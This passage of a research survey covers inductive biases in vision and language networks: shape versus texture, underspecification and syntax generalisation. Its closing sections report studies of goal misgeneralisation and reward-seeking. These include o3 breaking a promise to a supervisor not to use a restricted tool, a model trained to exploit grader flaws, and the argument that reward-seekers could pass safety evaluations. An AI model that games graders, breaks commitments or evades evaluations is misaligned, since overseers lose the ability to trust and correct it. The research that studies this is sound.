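| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | images with text | 77.8% |

The best of the 86 networks scored nearly as high as people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. BagNets, which can detect local patterns, scored close to chance. This suggests that the new patterns along the edges where pieces meet are not enough for a network to recognise the animal.

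Architecture does not explain the difference between the ViT trained on labels and SigLIP, because both are transformers of the same type and size. Their accuracy on ImageNet is almost equal, at 76.4 and 75.0 per cent. The objective or the training data must account for most of the 54-point gap, but this comparison cannot show which. SigLIP learned to match images with text from the web. The anagrams are paintings of animals on a grey background, so networks trained on many paintings may score higher on them. The ranking of networks with similar scores is uncertain, because with 72 pairs a score near 78 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points.

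Language can be at most part of the reason, since DINOv2 scored 61.1 per cent without any text in its main training. The low score of the ViT trained on labels also shows that a network may be able to combine information across the whole image but make little use of this ability.

Doshi and colleagues traced the ability inside DINOv2 by restricting attention in one part of the network at a time. The score fell sharply when each patch could exchange information only with patches at most two steps away, especially in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could exchange information only with more distant ones. Restricting attention to nearby patches lowered the score less for the ViT trained on labels, which had recognised few pairs to begin with.

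They also compared how similar the networks' internal responses were for pictures that shared pieces and for pictures that shared a category. In EVA-CLIP, another model trained on images with text, shared pieces mattered most in the early layers and hardly at all in the last ones, where shared category dominated. In a ResNet-50, responses to pictures with the same pieces remained more similar than responses to pictures of the same animal through the last layer.

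Training on stylised images, adversarial training and limiting the number of active units all raised the older shape score, but raised the anagram score only modestly or not at all. The two scores had a correlation of 0.64 across all the networks. The anagram score better predicted how much a network relied on the object rather than the background (a correlation of 0.76, against 0.32 for the older score).

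### Shading and depth

Most tests of shape show only an object's outline or reuse a photograph in which shading and texture are hard to separate. People can also see how light falls on a surface and infer its depth. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks had seemed more dependent on texture than they are because the tests lacked these cues.

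They took 100 3D models of objects in ten categories, such as elephants, mugs and telephones, and rendered each from 12 directions in plain white. They then covered the objects with the textures of other objects. One version kept the shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other, while the other filled the outline evenly with texture. Each version had 120,000 images, all on a black background.

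With only the outline, five networks classified an average of 35 per cent of the images by shape and 27 per cent by texture. Adding shading changed these figures to 46 and 19 per cent and raised the shape score from 56 to 70 per cent. Even with the outline alone, four of the five networks, including a standard ResNet-50, preferred shape. This agrees with Tartaglini and colleagues' finding that much of the apparent texture bias depends on texture in the background.

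People named 87 per cent of the shapes correctly from the outline and 92 per cent with shading. They were told to name the shape, whereas the networks were given no instructions. But even if every answer that matched the texture had counted as correct, no network would have reached the human score. The networks' lower scores therefore partly reflect a weaker ability to recognise shapes, not only a preference for texture.

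Shading also seemed to help people and networks in different ways. When people saw an object from a familiar angle, such as the front or side, they were right 95 per cent of the time with or without shading. From unfamiliar angles, shading raised their accuracy from 85 to 94 per cent. The networks gained more from shading at familiar angles (12 points) than at unfamiliar ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's depth, while networks use it as another surface pattern that makes an image resemble the training photographs. But people had almost no room to improve at familiar angles, so their results are weaker evidence for this difference than the networks' results.

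To test whether a network can learn to use shape as people do if its task requires it, the researchers retrained only the last layer of a ViT to name the shapes in the shaded images. Its accuracy on them rose from 62 to 97.7 per cent, so the earlier layers must already have contained much of the necessary information. On images with only an outline, it reached 83.4 per cent. When the researchers retrained all the layers, accuracy exceeded 97 per cent with or without shading and from every angle.

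The network had trained on the same 100 objects that appeared in the test, so it may have reached these seemingly superhuman figures by learning the outlines of those objects instead of learning to recognise shapes in general. The result for the last layer still fits the evidence from monkeys. In both cases, information about shape is present at a late stage of processing, and the preference depends on how later steps use it.

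The five networks also show how hard it is to isolate the effect of architecture. The ViT relied least on texture, and Swin, another transformer, relied on it most. The difference could arise because Swin exchanges information only within limited windows of the image, or because the ViT had trained on around 300 times as many images.

### Whether better models make human errors

Two systems can be equally accurate and still classify in different ways. One way to find out is to check whether they make mistakes on the same images. If a person is right with probability p₁ and a network with probability p₂, they will agree by chance on a share of images equal to

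c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency compares this with the share on which they actually agree, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a network and a person each classify 80 per cent of the images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they agree (both right or both wrong) on 68 per cent of the images by chance, and κ is 0. If half of the network's errors fall on images that the person also gets wrong, they agree on 80 per cent, and κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. If all their errors fall on the same images, κ is 1.

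In 2021, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 52 models with people and found that the best models had overtaken people in accuracy on most of their sets of distorted images. These models still got different images wrong than people did, though networks with quite different training objectives tended to make the same errors as each other. Models trained on much larger datasets came closer to the human pattern of errors, which is evidence that training data affect which images a model gets wrong more than the objective does.

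Similarity judgements are informative even where nobody makes a mistake. In the usual version, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. Researchers run the same test on a network by finding the two pictures that produce the most similar internal responses and counting the third as its choice. From many such choices, they can work out which properties people or networks use to compare objects.

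*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025) applies this method to people and to an image network. Both used a fairly small number of properties, some visual, such as colour or roundness, and some related to meaning, such as being an animal or a tool. Visual properties clearly dominated in the network, while people relied more on meaning. A single overall similarity score would not reveal this difference.

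Researchers can also train networks directly on human judgements. In 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues noted that people organise concepts at several levels, from breeds of dog up to living things, and that networks capture some of these levels poorly. They trained one model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out, then used its judgements to fine-tune other image models. The fine-tuned models matched people more closely on several tests, including one with comparisons at different levels of abstraction. As with adversarial training, the improvement came from adding human information that the original labels lacked, so it does not show that networks would acquire the same structure from larger datasets alone.

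### The convergence hypothesis

The opposite view is that networks will become more alike, and perhaps more human-like, just by getting better. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which *MAME* quotes as the claim that networks trained on different data for different purposes "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They argue that all the data comes from the same world, and that fewer ways of representing that world work for many tasks than for one, so good networks should end up with similar representations.

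Several findings fit this idea. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions of the responses inside varied networks and found that some recur across architectures and training objectives. These shared dimensions include properties related to meaning as well as simple image statistics. Stein (2025), in *“Nature Machine Intelligence” Study*, also reports that language models can predict how the human brain responds to pictures.

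Networks that share a design and are fitted flexibly to brain data could all look similar to the brain without having converged on an accurate model of the world. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* found that differently built networks predicted activity in human visual cortex about equally well after training and fitting. It attributes this to a feature the designs share, which is many layers of filters that each cover a limited area. Fitting also matters, because researchers weight a network's responses to match the brain data.

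The hypothesis also has trouble explaining why making networks better at recognising objects does not reliably improve their predictions of brain activity, as *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) notes. The paper attributes the match between networks and human visual processing to texture rather than overall form. Loke and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion from brain activity in 57 people. On this account, a network may predict the responses of visual cortex well without using shape the way people do when they categorise objects.

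Even CNNs' representations of texture may not match human perception. Researchers often describe a texture by how strongly pairs of network features vary together across an image, as style transfer does. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these statistics group textures as people do. CNNs with high scores on Brain-Score, a widely used measure of fit to the primate visual system, matched human groupings no better than those with low scores. Architecture may make some difference, since *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) found that vision transformers predicted human recognition of textures better than a CNN did.

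How closely a network seems to match human perception also depends on which level of features researchers compare. *MAME*, which uses people's responses to search for images that should look the same, found good agreement between people and networks on high-level features but not on low-level ones. One possible reason it gives is that the first filters of a ResNet-50 cover only 7 × 7 pixels and so miss broad, gradual changes in brightness.

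*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, 2026) proposes a stricter test of how well neural networks match the brain. The usual method measures how well a network predicts each brain region separately. The new one tests whether the network also reproduces the pattern of similarities between regions, which can be compared across brains. Networks that seemed equivalent on a single region differed sharply on this test. Höfling accepts that the usual scores are enough for choosing a network to predict brain activity, but argues that the stronger evidence is needed to claim that a network computes in the same way as the brain.

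## How the biases decide behaviour outside the labelled distribution

A network can give the same answers as people on almost every test photograph and still compute a different rule. If two rules disagree on a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution, their accuracies on that distribution differ by at most ε. When ε is zero, both rules fit the training labels equally well and score the same on any test set from the same source, so the network's inductive bias and chance determine which one it learns. On inputs from another source, the rules may disagree every time. For example, a rule that detects water and a rule that detects wings could both separate ships from aircraft in the training photographs, but they would disagree on photographs of seaplanes on water.

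### Networks with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They distinguish this from the case where an unwanted cue improves test accuracy. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks can carry information that the picture of the skin lacks, so the most accurate classifier for those photographs has to use them, even though the skin it is used on in practice will be unmarked. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a network could use the rule that works elsewhere without losing any test accuracy, but it may still learn a different rule.

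To find out how common this is, the researchers trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training images. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger CNN already trained on about 300 million photographs. They tested all 80 networks on ImageNet-C, which contains artificially damaged copies of the ordinary test photographs, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs taken by members of the public of objects in unusual places and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between networks in percentage points. The ImageNet-C results are for the highest of five levels of damage.

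| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network one standard deviation above the average recognised 22 per cent of the pixelated images, and a network one standard deviation below it recognised 17 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict which networks would do well on damaged ones, and a network that did well on one kind of damage did not reliably do well on another. BiT was more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed from one another.

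The networks had similar average accuracy on ObjectNet but often disagreed about individual images. On average, two ResNet-50s gave different labels to 51 per cent of ObjectNet images, compared with 25 per cent of ImageNet photographs from the same categories. Much of the disagreement on ObjectNet must be between wrong answers, since each network labelled only a quarter of the ObjectNet images correctly.

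D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in networks meant for clinical use. They tested ten classifiers of eye disease that differed only in the random seed used in the final stage of training. The classifiers performed similarly on images from camera types in the training data, but their accuracies varied more on images from a new camera type.

Retraining a network with different random seeds shows only how much the choice of rule depends on chance. A strong bias can lead networks to learn the same unwanted rule from every seed, so agreement between them is not evidence that the data determined the rule. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, for example, every network used the simplest coordinate and ignored the others.

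### Sketches, renditions and unusual positions

Networks that differ in more than their random seed can have the same accuracy on ImageNet but much larger differences in accuracy on other test sets. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues compared a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet with the largest version of CLIP, which had never trained on ImageNet's labels. The comparison included renditions of ImageNet objects, such as cartoons, paintings and toys.

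| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP with a large ViT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

This comparison is the clearest demonstration that an ordinary test score is a poor guide to accuracy on other kinds of image, but it does not isolate the effect of an inductive bias. CLIP had trained on 400 million images from the web, which surely included many drawings and cartoons, so the test images differed less from its training data than from the ResNet's.

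### Whether a preference for shape makes networks robust

Sketches and cartoons keep outlines but mostly lose fur and feathers. Geirhos and colleagues had suggested that a stronger preference for shape would make networks more robust in general. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 ResNet-50s. All were trained on ImageNet with no outside photographs, but by different methods, including augmentation, adversarial training, training without labels and newer recipes. Keeping the architecture fixed matters because a ViT may have both a higher shape score and better robustness for unrelated reasons. With the architecture fixed, many correlations from earlier studies disappeared.

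Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell as the shape score rose, with no clear exceptions, and this most regular pattern went against the claim. Only networks that strongly preferred texture made substantial gains on a collection of naturally difficult photographs, but that preference did not guarantee such gains. The network with the lowest shape score, 13 per cent, did 10.4 per cent worse on these photographs than the best one, whose shape score was 17 per cent.

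Among networks without adversarial training, the shape score predicted performance only on the tests of sketches, renditions and stylised images, and only moderately well. This link may be partly an artefact, because some of the 48 networks were trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which was one of these three tests. Adversarially trained networks performed best on these tests and against attacks when their shape score was near 50 per cent, and performed worse when it was higher.

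Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how well each network classified images that contained only fine detail, which people can hardly recognise. Networks that could classify some of these images did better on every group of tests except adversarial attacks. Even the best network recognised only about 9 per cent of them, so fine detail was at most a supplement to other cues. The researchers suspect that the test collections may share shortcuts with the training photographs, but think it unlikely that so many different collections all do.

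Ordinary accuracy still predicted performance on the other tests fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.79 when stylised images and attacks are left out. This does not contradict D'Amour and colleagues, whose networks shared a single training recipe and differed by only about a tenth of a point on ImageNet. A better recipe tends to improve performance on many kinds of image at once, while a random seed that gives slightly higher ImageNet accuracy does not.

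Some of the weak results may be due to the shape score itself. As Kim and colleagues found with adversarial training, a network can score high and still recognise outlines badly. The 2025 work on a developmental visual diet reported networks with both a strong preference for shape and better resistance to damaged images. But much of those networks' training used blurred, low-contrast pictures, which could explain the resistance without the shape preference. The evidence supports the narrow claim that using shape helps when a shift removes texture.

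### Which shifts a simplicity bias helps with

The same caution applies to a preference for simple functions. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP networks on CIFAR-10 with smoother units, which reduce sensitivity to fine detail. They then tested the networks on artificially damaged images, against PGD attacks, and on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer sets of 2,000 photographs each with the same ten classes. The table shows the ResNet-50's accuracy. A smoothness setting of 1.0 is the ordinary ReLU, and lower values are smoother.

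| Test | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.2% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.2% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| Damaged images, nine kinds | 79.7% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| PGD attacks | 41.2% | 40.7% | 28.1% | 26.6% |

At a setting of 0.7, the stronger bias reduced errors by 17 per cent on the original test set, CIFAR-10, and by 21 and 8 per cent on the two new collections, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. The network may have become better at classifying small photographs in general, with no special advantage when the distribution shifts.

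On damaged images the benefit peaked at 0.8 and then reversed, mainly because accuracy on one kind of noise fell from 38.6 to 26.2 per cent. Accuracy on blurred images rose slightly, from 92.3 to 93.9 per cent. That gain makes sense for a network that depends on coarse structure, but the drop under noise is harder to explain, since noise mostly affects fine detail. A ViT, which had a stronger bias towards coarse structure from the start, did best on damaged images when left unmodified.

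Most gradient-based attacks succeeded more often against the smoother networks. Chang and colleagues explain this by arguing that a network needs more complex boundaries between classes to withstand attacks. A thorough PGD attack of this size normally reduces the accuracy of a network without adversarial training to almost zero, so an accuracy of 41 per cent suggests that the attack was weak. Some of the difference in attack success could come from how easily an attacker finds errors in each network.

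Results were least consistent on iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera pictures used to test networks at new locations. With slightly smoother units, ResNet-101's score at new locations rose from 27.5 to 30.9, on a scale that weights rare and common species equally. ResNet-50's score rose at familiar locations but fell from 27.4 to 27.0 at new ones. The ViT improved by about two points whether its bias was strengthened or weakened. Chang and colleagues suggest that recognising animals in cluttered scenes requires more fine detail than classifying CIFAR-10 images.

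### Word order or grammar

Language offers cleaner examples than photographs because researchers can write down the competing rules. To turn "the bird can sing" into a question, a learner might move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "can the bird sing?", but they give different questions for "the bird that can sing has left". The word-order rule produces "can the bird that sing has left?", while the grammatical rule produces "has the bird that can sing left?"

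In *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained networks only on questions where the two rules agree, then tested them on sentences like the one about the bird that has left. In older networks that read a sentence word by word, the choice of rule depended on details with no obvious connection to grammar. For example, LSTMs and GRUs, which have similar designs, generalised differently. Across this task and a second one about verb forms, only networks with the tree structure of sentences built into their architecture consistently followed the grammatical rule.

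Petty and Frank reported in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) that transformers favoured a rule based on word order over one based on grammar, but later work showed that this depended on the training. In 2022, Mueller and colleagues obtained the grammatical rule by pretraining transformers on ordinary text. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty and colleagues kept training long after accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence had stopped improving, and some of their transformers then switched to the grammatical rule. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this switch, because it contains only familiar kinds of sentence.

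The training objective also matters. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers adopted the grammatical rule when they had to predict every word of both the sentence and the question, but not reliably when they had to produce only the question. They connect this to simplicity, because a grammar with nested phrases can describe the whole set of sentences more briefly than one based on word order. This resembles the description-length account of shortcuts, except that here the network has to describe more of the data.

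The random seed can affect which shortcuts a larger language model uses. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT, an early Google language model, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. On tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, models with similar test accuracy differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. The pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both affected this reliance.

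### Goals that agree in training

In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent chooses actions, and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

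The agent still avoided the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. They also found that the agent missed the coin much less often when the coin's position was random in even a few per cent of the training levels. The reward in those levels distinguished the two rules, so the choice between them no longer depended on the bias alone.

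*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) tracks training when the reward does distinguish an object from its usual location. An agent had to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. If training had stopped at this second stage, the agent would have been much like the one in CoinRun. With more training, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The estimated complexity of its solution rose as it lost less reward to mistakes.

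Going right is also a conspicuous and constant feature of CoinRun levels, whereas a coin is small. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents through more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identified salient features as a driver of the agents' behaviour in those environments. This parallels the finding that image classifiers rely too heavily on the most prominent cue.

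### Reward as a cue

Language models also learn by reinforcement, with an automatic grader scoring their answers. For most tasks, a model earns the same reward whether it tries to do what its developers intend or what it expects the grader to score highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second policy reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The definition excludes some cheating, because a model that skips difficult software tests out of habit may earn undeserved reward without representing the grader.

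Simply describing a grader in the prompt would be a poor test, because a capable model may disbelieve the description or recognise that researchers are testing it. Instead, the method changes the model's beliefs by further training:

1. Write articles and textbook passages which state that the grader rewards one behaviour, f, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
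2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same task and count how often each does f.

The result is a grader gap:

gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

The gap ranges from 100 points, for a model that always sides with the grader, to −100, for one that always sides with the other authority. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, explains that the opposing authority is necessary because, without it, a model that learned that the grader likes a certain style of code might assume that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

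Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
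|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, even though each set of documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The individual rates do not show how often o3 would normally break promises. Both sets of documents made the early version much more honest, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

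The researchers also used three harmless features of coding style, such as the type of quotation mark. Averaged over 14 tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, though more clearly on some tests than others. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, changed comparatively little. This counts against a general increase in deference, but later versions may have absorbed the documents better. In that case, an existing preference for the grader would produce a larger gap, while a model that gave two other authorities equal weight would still show no gap between them.

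As a check, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its graders. Its gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The difference between the trained and unmodified versions was much smaller for another model, Kimi K2.5, which matched the other researchers' impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

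The rise during training may not happen in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the result for o3, but it does mean we can't safely assume that all reinforcement learning on graded tasks has the same effect.

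### Predicting which traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the basic mechanism with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative growth

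Suppose a model mentions its grader in 20 per cent of its answers. These answers are rewarded 60 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, perhaps because the model also thinks longer about the task when it mentions the grader. If a training step scales the probability of each kind of answer in proportion to its average reward, the share that mention the grader rises to 0.12/0.52, or 23 per cent. After ten such steps it is 61 per cent, even if mentioning the grader never improved an answer.

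In the paper's simulation, an action's quality determined the reward, and a separate trait was only correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no action had the trait at the start, it could not spread. A model's tendencies before reinforcement learning therefore limit what the reward can select, much as the prior over functions affects what a classifier learns.

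*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to predict when reward-seeking will emerge. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to grow with further training, because working out what the grader rewards scores well in many environments.

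The prediction about variety comes from a model, not from measurements. The o3 results do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues followed only one run and so could not compare runs with more and less varied tasks. If the prediction is correct, variety has the opposite effect here from its effect on Waterbirds-style shortcuts. Photographs from more places make the background a less reliable cue to the bird, but every training environment has a grader whose preferences predict the reward.

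### From behaviour to aims

A researcher who infers an agent's aim from its behaviour faces the same problem as the network, because several aims can fit the same data. Moving the coin in CoinRun rules out "reach the coin", but "go right" and "reach the wall at the end" both remain possible. The grader experiments separate deference to the grader from deference to leadership on the tasks tested, but they do not show whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to avoid modification. Højmark and colleagues say their definition of reward-seeking covers both. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, since a model might attend to graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

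These cases give reason to doubt that an advanced system must have the aim its developers intended just because it behaved well throughout training. They do not show that its aim is probably different. Langosco and colleagues built the ambiguity into their game, so the agent's failure does not show how often such ambiguities arise by accident. Transformers trained on ambiguous questions learned the intended rule under some conditions. The experiments also do not establish that a system has a single aim that stays the same across situations.

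The usual remedy for an ambiguous goal is to add training cases in which the candidate goals conflict, as with the randomly placed coins. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work for reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will earn full reward in the new cases too, so training won't penalise it. For the same reason, it may also do well on safety evaluations. They recommend testing saved versions throughout training, while researchers can still compare the model with earlier versions.
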